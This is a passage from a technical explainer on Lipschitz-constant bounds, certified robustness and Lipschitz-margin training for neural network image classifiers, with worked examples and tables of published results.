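(8Δh1Δv1 − 4Δh1²) + (2Δh2Δv2 − Δh2²)

Completing the square shows that this is at most 4Δv1² + Δv2². Substituting Δv1 = Δx1 + Δx2 and Δv2 = 3(Δx1 − Δx2) gives an upper bound of 18‖Δx‖², so Λ ≤ √18 ≈ 4.24, which is the exact constant.

LipSDP is not exact in general. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has Lipschitz constant 0, but LipSDP gives 1 because its conditions constrain each hidden unit separately and do not include the fact that the two are always equal.

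| ℓ2 bound | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 2.83 | 8.49 |
| Path norm | 4.47 | 7.21 |
| LipLT | 2.83 | 6.36 |
| LipSDP | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| Exact constant | 2.83 | 4.24 |

The path-norm row uses the ℓ2 length of the outputs from the forward pass. On the first network, its bound is larger than the plain product, which illustrates how converting between norms can loosen a bound. All the bounds in the table are valid, so one can compute several and take the smallest.

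LipSDP scales poorly because its matrix is large. In the form given by *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the matrix has a row for every input, hidden unit and output. A network with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten logits needs 6,082 rows and about 37 million entries, most of them zero. According to the paper, LipSDP gives the least conservative bounds of any polynomial-time method but has severe problems on the deep and wide networks used in practice. Later versions split the program into smaller ones or convert it for simpler iterative solvers, but the paper still describes them as much less scalable than the product.

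Any weights t that satisfy the condition give a valid bound, so one can choose them by formula instead of searching for the best ones. Setting both to 4, the square of W2's spectral norm, gives a bound of 6.41 for the second network, which improves on 8.49. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes several recent methods that construct weights by formula. It also describes EP-LipSDP, which restates the program as an eigenvalue problem and keeps the optimal bound.

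Computing the exact constant Λ is NP-hard, and every known algorithm for it can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Each hidden ReLU is either on or off, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own matrix. With 100 units that is about 10³⁰. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists exact methods based on mixed-integer programming and on branch-and-bound, which repeatedly splits the problem and discards parts that cannot contain the maximum. The quadratic program that Latorre and colleagues relax to get their bounds is also NP-hard, according to the paper.

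**Local constants.** A robustness bound at one input needs a constant only for the ball around that input. At (0.5, 1), the values entering the second network's two ReLUs are 1.5 and −1.5. An input change of size ε moves the second value by at most 4.24ε, so the second ReLU stays off when ε is below 0.354. Only the first row of W1 then matters, and the constant is 2.83 instead of 4.24. With a larger radius, the second ReLU can switch on, and 2.83 no longer holds throughout the ball.

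Deeper networks need the same kind of limits at every layer, recomputed for every input and radius. Fazlyab and colleagues wanted a bound they could use repeatedly during training, so they chose a global one. They also question whether local Lipschitz constants have any advantage over methods that directly bound the outputs on a ball, since those methods can be more accurate with a similar amount of computation.

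**Differences between logits.** The predicted class depends on differences between logits, such as z1 − z2. If the whole logit vector has Lipschitz constant Λ in ℓ2, any difference between two logits has a constant of at most √2·Λ. For the first network this bound is 4, but the actual constants of z1 − z2 and z1 − z3 are 3.16 and 2.83. Subtracting the corresponding rows of the last weight matrix gives a network with one output, and the constant of that network is the constant of the difference.

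Fazlyab and colleagues compared these approaches on convolutional networks. The table shows their average bounds on the difference between two logits.

| Data set | √2Λ, product | Direct difference, product | √2Λ, LipLT | Direct difference, LipLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,759.63 | 266.08 | 419.83 | 64.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 139.75 | 93.52 | 23.43 | 11.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2,057.00 | 313.62 | 60.37 | 9.46 |

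On MNIST, using both improvements reduces the bound by a factor of 43. The comparison probably favours LipLT, because Fazlyab and colleagues trained these networks with a penalty that used the LipLT bound. Treating every pair of classes separately takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Ten classes have 45 pairs, and the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet have 19,900. However, checking one prediction requires only the pairs that include the predicted class.

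### Parseval networks

A tighter estimate doesn't change the network, so if Λ really is large, only training or design can reduce it. Cisse and colleagues designed Parseval networks to keep every hidden layer's constant near 1, so that the product cannot grow with depth.

They keep the rows of each weight matrix orthonormal, meaning that each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. This makes all the singular values 1. Fixing only the lengths of the rows would not keep the spectral norm at 1. A matrix with 100 identical rows of length 1 has spectral norm 10, because an input equal to that row produces 100 outputs of 1, which form a vector of length 10.

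Orthonormal rows also make the product bound tighter. A square matrix with equal singular values stretches every direction by the same amount, so it has no direction of greatest stretch that could be misaligned with the next layer's. W1 in the first example network has orthonormal rows up to a factor of √2.

Training with orthonormal rows alternates two updates. The first is an ordinary gradient step on the loss, which generally destroys the orthonormality. The second partly restores it:

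W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This acts on each singular value σ separately and leaves the directions alone:

σ ← (1 + β)σ − βσ³

A singular value of 1 does not change, and a small departure from 1 shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 2β per update. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 1.2 becomes 0.936, then 0.994, then 0.99995. Brau and colleagues point out that at this β the update is one step of Björck–Bowie orthogonalisation, a standard method for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. The update can diverge if the initial singular values are too large. For example, a value of 3 would become −9 and then diverge. Rescaling the matrix to a spectral norm of at most 1 beforehand prevents this.

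Cisse and colleagues used much smaller values of β, including 0.0003 for the CIFAR data sets. At that value, a singular value's small departure from 1 takes about 1,155 updates to halve, or roughly three passes through the training set, and every gradient step can add a new departure. In their fully connected networks, they saved time by updating only a random 30% of the rows at each step. The singular values they measured in those networks after training were tightly concentrated around 1, but the method does not guarantee this.

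The bound for a convolution has an extra factor of √(2k + 1), because each input appears in up to 2k + 1 windows. Cisse and colleagues keep the rows of the kernel matrix orthonormal and divide the output by this factor to cancel it.

At skip connections, adding two branches with constant 1 would give 2, and ten successive additions of this kind would give 1,024. Parseval networks instead take a weighted average (a convex combination) of the branches, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The result has constant at most 1 if every branch does. The network learns these weights, and after each gradient step, training moves them to the nearest valid weights by subtracting the same amount from each and replacing negative results with zero. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.7 and 0.3.

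The last layer has no such constraint. Ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits its norm and therefore the constant of the whole network.

### What the Parseval experiments measured

Cisse and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. They measured the size of an attack as a signal-to-noise ratio, 20 log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖), where x is the image and δ is the perturbation. A ratio of 40 means the perturbation has 1% of the image's ℓ2 length, and lower ratios mean larger perturbations. They also repeated the comparison with adversarial training, which included attacked images in the training data.

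| CIFAR-100 accuracy | No attack | Ratio 50 | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.70% | 65.76% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| Parseval | 80.72% | 72.43% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| Standard, adversarial training | 79.23% | 67.06% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| Parseval, adversarial training | 80.19% | 73.41% | 58.86% | 39.56% |

At a ratio of 40, Parseval training without adversarial training raised accuracy from 44.62% to 55.41%, and accuracy on unaltered images also rose slightly. Adversarial training alone gave slightly higher accuracy at that ratio, 56.71%. With the largest perturbations, adding Parseval constraints to adversarial training lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at a ratio of 40 rose less, from 76.62% to 81.76%.

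The attack takes a single gradient step, so the true worst-case accuracy may be far lower than any of these numbers. It also limits perturbations in ℓ∞, while the constraints target ℓ2. The results are therefore weak evidence for robustness. They also don't test the bound itself, because Cisse and colleagues did not compute guarantees for individual images.

### Layers that hold the constraint by design

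Later methods make the constraint part of the layer. Most of those in the review by Brau and colleagues start from an unrestricted matrix θ, which training can change freely, and convert it into a weight matrix with spectral norm at most 1. The Cayley transform, for example, forms A = θ − θᵀ and uses

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

which is orthogonal for every θ. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) use a cheaper formula. They divide each column of θ by the square root of the summed absolute values in the matching row of θᵀθ. For θ = [[1, 1], [3, −3]], both sums are 10 + 8 = 18, and dividing by √18 gives a matrix with singular values 1 and 1/3. The norm limit holds, but the smaller singular value shrinks some changes more than necessary.

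The conversion runs on every forward pass during training. After training, one can usually store W and use it like any other weight matrix. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) are an exception because they recompute a matrix exponential from a series for each input. Truncating the series also leaves a small error in the constraint.

Another approach starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser so that they remain orthogonal. Each update removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, then moves along the curved set of orthogonal matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolution kernels. LipNeXt, a 2026 design that uses this approach, replaces convolutions with image shifts placed between orthogonal matrices. A shift only rearranges entries, so it preserves the norm.

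All of these layers give Λ ≤ 1 by construction, so Λ doesn't need to be estimated after training. The true constant can still be smaller. Fazlyab and colleagues warn that stacking many layers whose constants are below 1 can make a network contract its inputs too much.

### When the computed constant is too small

Every bound that uses spectral norms depends on computing them correctly, and the usual method is power iteration. It starts with a random vector v, repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW and rescales it to length 1, and then takes ‖Wv‖ as the estimate. The repeated multiplication turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. Because ‖Wv‖ is the stretch in only one direction, while the spectral norm is the maximum over all directions, the estimate is never too large and is usually too small.

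Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. The method, from *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), starts with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least as large as the biggest one. Each iteration replaces the matrix G with GᵀG, which squares every singular value and makes the largest dominate the sum. Taking the matching root of the Frobenius norm undoes the squaring:

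(σ1^(2^t) + σ2^(2^t) + …)^(1/2^t)

Here t is 1 at the start and rises by 1 with each iteration. For W2 in the example, with singular values 2 and 1, the two methods give:

| Iterations | Power iteration from (0.1, 0.995) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.191 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.779 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.982 | 2.000002 |

Gram iteration gives a valid upper bound no matter when it stops. The numbers grow very quickly, so an implementation rescales the matrix at each step and must undo the rescaling at the end for the result to remain an upper bound. The fast convergence in the table depends on one singular value being larger than the rest. For a matrix with 1,000 equal singular values, as in an orthogonal layer, the estimate is still 24% too high after four iterations.

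Underestimates compound across layers. If power iteration falls 1% short at each of ten layers, the product is 9.6% too small, and any guaranteed radius computed by dividing by Λ is 10.6% too large. Power iteration can also fail because of its starting vector. Starting from (0, 1), it returns 1 for W2 however long it runs, because that vector has no component in the direction that W2 doubles.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that existing certification programs were unsound in exploitable ways. Brau and colleagues describe one of the paper's demonstrations, which used the reference code for GloRo, a method that trains networks to have certified predictions. The program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, yet an even larger share of the images had adversarial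 examples within that radius.

A correct theorem about Lipschitz constants cannot rule out errors in the certification program, so Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Rounding can cause errors elsewhere too. LipNeXt uses reduced-precision arithmetic to enforce its orthogonality constraint with less computation, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether LipNeXt's constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, including training.

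## From an input radius to a bound on the loss and the class

With λ and Λ in hand, bounding the loss around one input takes a forward pass and an addition. The bound is

worst-case loss ≤ ℓ + λΛε

where ℓ is the loss at the unperturbed input and Λε, written r below, is the most that the logits can move. For the example network under cross-entropy, ℓ = 0.124, λ = √2 and Λ = 2√2, all in the ℓ2 norm. At ε = 0.1 the logits move by at most 0.283, the loss rises by at most 0.4, and the bound is 0.524.

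The loss at any point in the ball is a lower bound on the worst case, so a gradient step can show how loose the simple bound is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (−0.160, −0.306), which has length 0.345. To first order, moving 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by 0.035, to 0.158. The actual loss there is 0.163. It must be at least the first-order estimate because the network is linear throughout the ball, which makes cross-entropy a convex function of the input. Maximising over the whole ball also gives 0.163 to three decimals, so the simple bound allows a rise about ten times the real one.

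Cisse and colleagues use this step as an attack, but their printed formula for ℓ2 is ε times the gradient, without dividing by the gradient's length. In the example, the printed formula gives a step only 0.035 long and a loss of 0.136.

### Matching the norms

Robustness tests on small colour images often use an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 ≈ 0.031, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8 steps out of 255. For the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 image, the matching ℓ2 radius is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. Even for a network with Λ = 1, cross-entropy could rise by up to √2 × 1.74 ≈ 2.46, which is more than log 10 ≈ 2.30, the loss of a ten-class network that gives every class the same probability.

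The factor √d, for d input values, covers the case in which the network is most sensitive to a change spread evenly over the whole image. A mixed operator norm checks whether it is:

‖W‖∞→2 = the largest ‖Wδ‖₂ over all δ with entries between −1 and 1

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies this norm to a linear first layer and multiplies the result by an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant for the rest of the network. The mixed norm is at most √d times the spectral norm. It lies between the length of the longest column of W and the sum of the column lengths.

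Suppose the first layer copies ten of the 3,072 values into ten hidden units and gives the rest zero weight. Its spectral norm is 1, so converting the radius gives a constant of 55.4. The mixed norm is √10 ≈ 3.16, because only ten entries of the perturbation matter. If the layer copied all 3,072 values, the mixed norm would also be 55.4, so using it would not tighten the bound.

Computing the mixed norm exactly can require a search over all vectors whose entries are each 1 or −1, and there are 2³⁰⁷² such vectors with 3,072 entries. The smaller of the two upper bounds is a practical substitute. For the layer that copies ten values, the column lengths sum to 10.

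For the example network and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, three valid combinations of norms give two different bounds:

| Norms | Radius | Λ | λ | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ for inputs and logits | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 0.924 |
| ℓ2 for both, after converting the radius | 0.141 | 2.83 | √2 | 0.690 |
| ℓ∞ for inputs, ℓ2 for logits | 0.1 | 4 | √2 | 0.690 |

The mixed norm does not improve on conversion here, because the direction the network stretches most, (1, 1), points to a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. The true worst case is 0.180, at the corner (0.9, 0.4). Most of the remaining error comes from λ.

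### Two sharper bounds for cross-entropy

The simple bound uses the maximum slope of cross-entropy, √2, for the whole step. The slope at the example's logits is only 0.144, so a tighter bound starts from that value and uses a limit on how fast the slope can grow.

The gradient of the loss in the logits is p − e_y, in which only p changes as the logits move. Softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2, as Nair proved, so at a distance s from the starting logits the slope is at most ‖p − e_y‖ + s/2. Integrating from 0 to r gives

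worst-case loss ≤ ℓ + ‖p − e_y‖r + r²/4

In the example, the bound is 0.124 + 0.041 + 0.020 = 0.185. Using the looser softmax constant of 1 would double the last term and raise the bound to 0.205.

The training loss in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) is the same kind of expansion. It contains the logits of a particular perturbed image, so it bounds the loss for that perturbation. Replacing the actual logit change with r makes the bound cover the whole ball.

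The quadratic term makes this bound worse than the simple one when r exceeds 4(√2 − ‖p − e_y‖), which corresponds to ε = 1.80 in the example.

A second bound comes from the differences between logits. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write cross-entropy as

ℓ = log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(z_k − z_y))

If the logits move by at most r in ℓ2, each difference z_k − z_y rises by at most √2r. Every exponential therefore grows by a factor of at most exp(√2r), and so does their sum, which equals exp(ℓ) − 1. Substituting gives

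worst-case loss ≤ log(1 + exp(√2r)(exp(ℓ) − 1))

For the example, exp(ℓ) − 1 = 0.132 and exp(0.4) = 1.492, so the bound is log 1.197 ≈ 0.180. The bound never exceeds ℓ + √2r. For small losses it is roughly exp(√2r) times ℓ, and ℓ is very small for a confident correct prediction.

Which bound is smaller depends on how the network spreads probability over the wrong classes. A logit change of length r can make at most one wrong class gain √2r on the true one, because it must put all its length into raising that class's logit and lowering the true one. The second bound allows every wrong class that gain at once. The first bound uses the actual gradient, which is shorter when many classes share the wrong probability. With 1,000 classes, probability 0.5 on the true class, the rest spread evenly, and r = 0.283, the first bound is 0.855 and the second is 0.913. Both are valid, so one can compute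 both and keep the smaller.

Using a separate constant for each difference tightens the second bound. In the example these constants are √10 ≈ 3.16 and 2.83, so the two gaps of 2.5 and 3 shrink by at most 3.16ε and 2.83ε.

| Bound on the worst-case loss | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ + √2r | 0.524 | 2.124 |
| ℓ + ‖p − e_y‖r + r²/4 | 0.185 | 0.828 |
| log(1 + exp(√2r)(exp(ℓ) − 1)) | 0.180 | 0.680 |
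| The same, with a constant for each difference | 0.164 | 0.472 |
| True worst case | 0.163 | 0.459 |

No bound that uses only z and r can go below about 0.172 at ε = 0.1, because some logit change of length 0.283 raises the loss that far. The network cannot produce that change, because it never moves the third logit and its largest possible effect on the second is half its largest effect on the first. The separate constants account for some of this.

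The argument about differences works for other losses and other ways of bounding the network. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021) proves an upper bound on the worst-case loss under conditions that include translation invariance, which means that adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. Cross-entropy and the hinge loss meet these conditions, but squared error does not. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) also bounds the worst-case cross-entropy loss, but it limits the network's outputs using a convex relaxation of the whole network instead of a Lipschitz constant. Those limits hold only around the given input and take more work to compute.

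### Lipschitz-margin training

The second bound is also a training loss. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, wanted networks whose predictions provably survive any ℓ2 perturbation up to a chosen size ε. During training they add √2Λε to every logit except the true class's and then apply the usual loss. With cross-entropy this gives

log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(z_k + √2Λε − z_y)) = log(1 + exp(√2Λε)(exp(ℓ) − 1))

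which is the second bound with r = Λε. In the example at ε = 0.1, the logits (3, 0.5, 0) become (3, 0.9, 0.4), and their cross-entropy is 0.180. Minimising this loss therefore minimises a proved ceiling on the worst case, whereas training on attacked images minimises a lower bound on it. Training can reduce the ceiling by widening the gaps between logits or by reducing Λ.

In practice, Tsuzuku and colleagues weaken the loss slightly to keep training stable. They never add more than the current margin, and they add nothing when the prediction is wrong, so the loss is no longer an upper bound for those examples. They also start with a small ε and raise it over the first five epochs. If ε is very large, the loss is lowest when the network gives the same output for every input, which makes it robust but unable to tell classes apart.

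Ordinary training gave a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, for 28 by 28 images, a median certified radius of 0.012. Lipschitz-margin training raised it to 1.02, slightly more than 0.97, the median size of the perturbations that fooled the ordinarily trained network.

The norm matters when comparing this result with others. On 784 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1.02 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.02/√784 ≈ 0.036. According to Tsuzuku and colleagues, the convex relaxation method guaranteed an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples with the same architecture. The general relation between the norms, used alone, converts that to an ℓ2 radius of only 0.1, so each method gives the stronger guarantee in the norm it was designed for.

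In a second experiment, Tsuzuku and colleagues used a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They attacked the network using the Carlini–Wagner method with limits on the ℓ2 size of the perturbation.

| SVHN accuracy | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Spectral norm penalty | Parseval network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.38% | 98.31% | 98.27% | 98.30% |
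| Size 0.2 | 86.90% | 72.38% | 73.66% | 71.35% |
| Size 0.5 | 55.11% | 20.98% | 20.35% | 17.92% |
| Size 1.0 | 17.69% | 2.02% | 1.39% | 0.94% |

The Parseval constraints and the spectral norm penalty, which both act on the weights alone, did no better overall than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues say their method did better because it enlarges the margin as well as limiting Λ, and because it includes batch normalisation in Λ, whereas in the other networks batch normalisation can undo the limits on the weights. The comparison does not show how much each reason contributes. The median certified radius was just above 0.029, much smaller than the attacks in the table, so for most of the accuracy at size 0.2 the only evidence is that one attack failed.

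Later methods keep the same offset. Brau and colleagues describe the current form of the loss as subtracting the offset from the true class's logit, which gives the same probabilities as adding it to all the other logits. GloRo instead appends an extra class, whose logit is the highest competing logit plus √2Λε. GloRo certifies the prediction at radius ε if the extra class does not have the highest logit. In the example, the extra logit is 0.9 at ε = 0.1, below the predicted class's logit of 3. At ε = 0.7 it is 3.3, so GloRo does not certify the prediction.

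### From a loss to a class

If the upper bound on the worst-case cross-entropy over the ball is below log 2 ≈ 0.693, the network predicts the correct class throughout the ball. Since ℓ = −log p_y, a loss below log 2 means that p_y is above 1/2. The other classes then share less than 1/2, so none of them can have a higher probability.

No higher threshold works in general, since with two classes a tie gives a loss of exactly log 2. With more classes, a prediction can be correct even when its loss is above the threshold. For example, if the first class is the right one, probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) give a correct prediction with a loss of 0.916. With K classes, a correct prediction can have a loss of almost log K.

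The threshold also bounds the error rate over a test set. Every misclassified example has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.693, so if the mean worst-case loss is at most 0.2, perturbations can cause errors on at most 0.2/0.693 ≈ 29% of the examples.

Setting a loss bound equal to log 2 and solving for ε turns it into a certified radius. For the simple bound this gives

ε = (log 2 − ℓ)/(√2Λ)

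which is 0.142 in the example. The first sharper bound gives 0.441. For the second, the condition is exp(√2Λε)(exp(ℓ) − 1) < 1, so

ε = −log(exp(ℓ) − 1)/(√2Λ)

which is 0.506.

Even if the loss were zero, the simple formula could not certify a radius larger than log 2/(√2Λ), or 0.173 in the example. Increasing a network's margin without increasing Λ brings the radius closer to this limit but never past it. The second formula has no such limit, because −log(exp(ℓ) − 1) grows without bound as the loss approaches zero.

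### The certified radius from the margin

One can also skip the loss. The difference between two logits has constant √2Λ, so a perturbation of size ε shrinks the margin by at most √2Λε. The predicted class cannot change while the margin stays positive, which gives the certified radius

ε = margin/(√2Λ)

This certificate, which Tsuzuku and colleagues prove, gives 2.5/4 = 0.625 in the example.

Brau and colleagues give the version for any ℓp norm, margin/(2^(1/q)Λ), where q is the dual exponent and Λ uses ℓp for both inputs and logits. The divisor is 2Λ for ℓ∞ and Λ for ℓ1. The factor 2^(1/q) is also the Lipschitz constant of cross-entropy, and it arises for the same reason in both cases.

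The margin certificate can be computed without the true label. At test time it guarantees that the network's prediction stays the same within the certified radius, but as Brau and colleagues point out, that prediction may be confidently wrong. Certified robust accuracy, the measure the field usually reports, therefore counts only predictions that are both correct and certified at a chosen ε. To save computation, Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest using the radius on unlabelled inputs and running computationally heavier checks only where it is small.

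A large margin guarantees little robustness when Λ is large. Brau and colleagues compare two networks at the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

For the example network, the different methods compare as follows:

| Method | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
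| ℓ + √2Λε below log 2 | 0.142 |
| First sharper bound below log 2 | 0.441 |
| Second sharper bound below log 2 | 0.506 |
| Margin/(√2Λ) | 0.625 |
| Margin, with a constant for each difference | 0.791 |
| True distance to another class | 0.791 |

The increase from 0.142 to 0.506 arises because the simple bound uses a slope of √2 from the start, while the actual slope of the loss starts near zero for a confident correct prediction.

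The step from 0.506 to 0.625 comes from the third class. A loss of log 2 only means that the two wrong classes together have as much probability as the true one, whereas an error requires one of them to match it alone. The second loss formula can be written as

−log(exp(ℓ) − 1) = margin − log(1 + the other wrong classes' exponentials relative to the leading one)

In the example, the subtracted term is log(1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.474. With two classes it is zero, and the loss and the margin give the same radius. With K classes the term is at most log(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000.

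The radius increases from 0.625 to 2.5/√10 = 0.791 when we replace the upper bound √2Λ = 4 with the actual Lipschitz constant of z1 − z2, which is √10. The constant would be 4 only if some input change lowered the first logit and raised the second equally, with the logit vector changing at the maximum rate Λ. The network's most sensitive direction, (1, 1), moves only the first logit. No radius larger than 0.791 is possible, because the point (0.75, −0.25) is at that distance from the input and has logits (1, 1, 0), so the first two classes tie. The loss there is 0.862, well above log 2.

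Given only the margin and Λ, 0.625 is the largest radius that can be guaranteed. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) points out that some function with the same constant and margin reaches a tie at exactly that radius. Adding the separate constants of the two logits does not give a larger radius, since 2.83 + 1.41 = 4.24 is larger than 4. Fazlyab and colleagues instead bound the constant of the difference between the logits directly, which in this example gives the exact distance.

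### A constant for the neighbourhood

Hein and Andriushchenko derived their certificate from gradients near the input instead of a global constant. Let c be the predicted class and choose a radius R. Within the ball of radius R, find the largest dual norm of the gradient of z_c − z_j for each other class j, and call it L_j(R). The prediction cannot change within

ε = min(R, the smallest value of (z_c − z_j)/L_j(R) over j)

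and one may choose the R that makes this largest. The proof integrates the gradient of the difference along the line from x to the perturbed input. The certificate cannot exceed R, because L_j(R) says nothing about gradients outside the ball. A larger R raises this cap but can also raise L_j(R).

The second network from the discussion of Λ, with W1 = [[1, 1], [3, −3]], has logits (3, 0, 0) at the input (−0.5, 2), where its second hidden unit is off. The global Λ is 4.24, which gives a certificate of 3/6 = 0.5, and the global constant of z1 − z2 is 5.10, which gives 0.588. The second unit stays off within a distance of 1.77 of this input, so for R = 1.5 only the first unit matters. The constant is then 2.83 and the certificate is 3/2.83 ≈ 1.06, which is the exact distance to the point where all three logits tie. The original theorem assumes differentiable outputs, but the same integration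 works for ReLU.

Hein and Andriushchenko argue that global constants are poorly suited to good classifiers. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat within each class and change sharply between classes, so its global constant would reflect only the sharp changes. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, and their certificate is exact. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than bounds from global ones. They computed the local constants for networks with one hidden layer and note that the computation required increases rapidly with more layers.

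Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to measure how much each source contributes to the slack in a certificate. They compared the certified radius with the radii that better constants would give, and with the smallest perturbation that the DeepFool attack found.

| Ratio | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Radius from estimated global constant ÷ certified radius | 39.9 | 1.42 |
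| Radius from estimated local constant ÷ radius from global | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Smallest perturbation found ÷ radius from local constant | 1.82 | 1.15 |

On these figures, an ordinary network's certificate is poor mainly because the computed Λ is far too large, and a local constant would add little. The second conclusion is less certain because Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated each local constant from gradients at 100 randomly perturbed copies of an input, then took the largest estimate as the global constant. This method would have missed steep regions away from the data, the regions Hein and Andriushchenko had in mind. The ratio of 1.13 is therefore probably too low, and 39.9 is probably too high.

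### Rescaling the logits

Tsuzuku and colleagues object to the reasoning behind Parseval networks, which is to limit the loss by limiting Λ. They argue that an adversarial example changes the predicted class, and the loss that counts errors as 0 or 1 is not continuous, so it has no Lipschitz constant. They add that rescaling defeats the argument, because dividing all the logits by 10 makes λΛε ten times smaller without changing any adversarial example.

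Multiplying the example's logits by a scale τ shows what happens to each quantity:

| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Λ | 0.283 | 2.83 | 28.3 |
| λΛε at ε = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Loss at x | 0.924 | 0.124 | 0.00000000001 |
| ℓ + λΛε at ε = 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.524 | 4.000 |
| Radius from the simple loss bound | none | 0.142 | 0.017 |
| Radius from the second sharper bound | none | 0.506 | 0.625 |
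| Radius from the margin | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| True distance | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.791 |

The margin and Λ both grow in proportion to τ, so their ratio does not change. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) notes, however, that cross-entropy does depend on the scale of the logits, though not on a shift, and that an ordinary network can learn the scale in its last layer. *LiST* (2026) explicitly treats a temperature that divides the logits as part of the network's Lipschitz constant.

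The objection is right that a small λΛε does not by itself show that the network is robust, since the logits may merely be small. At τ = 0.1, λΛε is small but the loss is too high to certify anything. A bound on cross-entropy can still rule out adversarial examples, and does so at any scale if it puts the full worst-case loss below log 2. As τ grows, the second sharper bound approaches the margin certificate, because the exponentials of the less likely classes become negligible next to the leading one.

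Unlike the margin certificate, the loss bound also gives a minimum probability for the true class. If the worst-case loss is at most C, that probability is at least exp(−C) throughout the ball. Rescaling changes the probability, so the bound must change too.

In *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020) show experimentally that a classifier's confidence can fall while its accuracy stays the same. They classified points in a square as belonging to black or white cells, and looked for the classifier with the smallest Lipschitz constant among those whose loss was within a set amount of the optimum. As they raised that amount towards 0.25, accuracy stayed at 93% while confidence fell steadily. At 0.25, confidence reached 50% and accuracy dropped to 54%.

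Which guarantee is useful depends on how the prediction is used. Suppose a system accepts an answer automatically only if its probability is above 0.8 and otherwise asks a person. For the example network at ε = 0.1, the second sharper bound guarantees a probability of at least exp(−0.180) ≈ 0.84, so no perturbation of that size can send a correct answer for review. The simple bound guarantees only 0.59. The margin certificate guarantees that the class stays the same up to ε = 0.625, but at that distance the true class's probability can be as low as 0.54.

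## How the scale of the logits changes training and robustness

Rescaling a trained network's logits does not change its predictions or certified radii. But the scale matters during training, because cross-entropy depends on it and the loss determines which network results.

### Why the logits grow

Doubling W2 in the example network changes the logits to (6, 1, 0), lowers the loss from 0.124 to 0.0092, and doubles Λ to 5.66. Scaling up the logits also lowers the loss on a whole training set once the network classifies every example correctly. Each difference z_k − z_y is then negative, so multiplying all logits by a factor above 1 shrinks every exponential in the loss, and larger weights can always reduce the loss further. Scaling stops helping only if the network gets some examples wrong, because larger logits eventually raise the loss on those.

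Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, state a theorem that assumes a network can output any logits at each training input. The logits that minimise cross-entropy are then infinite, and if the data contain at least two classes, the minimising function has no finite Lipschitz constant. They add that this alone does not make a network vulnerable, since the gaps between its logits at the training inputs are also infinite.

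Two older remedies make the loss-minimizing logits finite. Label smoothing sets the target probability of the true class below 1. With ten classes and a target of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by log 81 ≈ 4.39, and it rises if the gap widens further. Logit squeezing adds a penalty (w/2)‖z‖² to the loss. Setting the gradient to zero gives z = (e_y − p)/w, so the loss-minimizing logit vector is shorter than √2/w.

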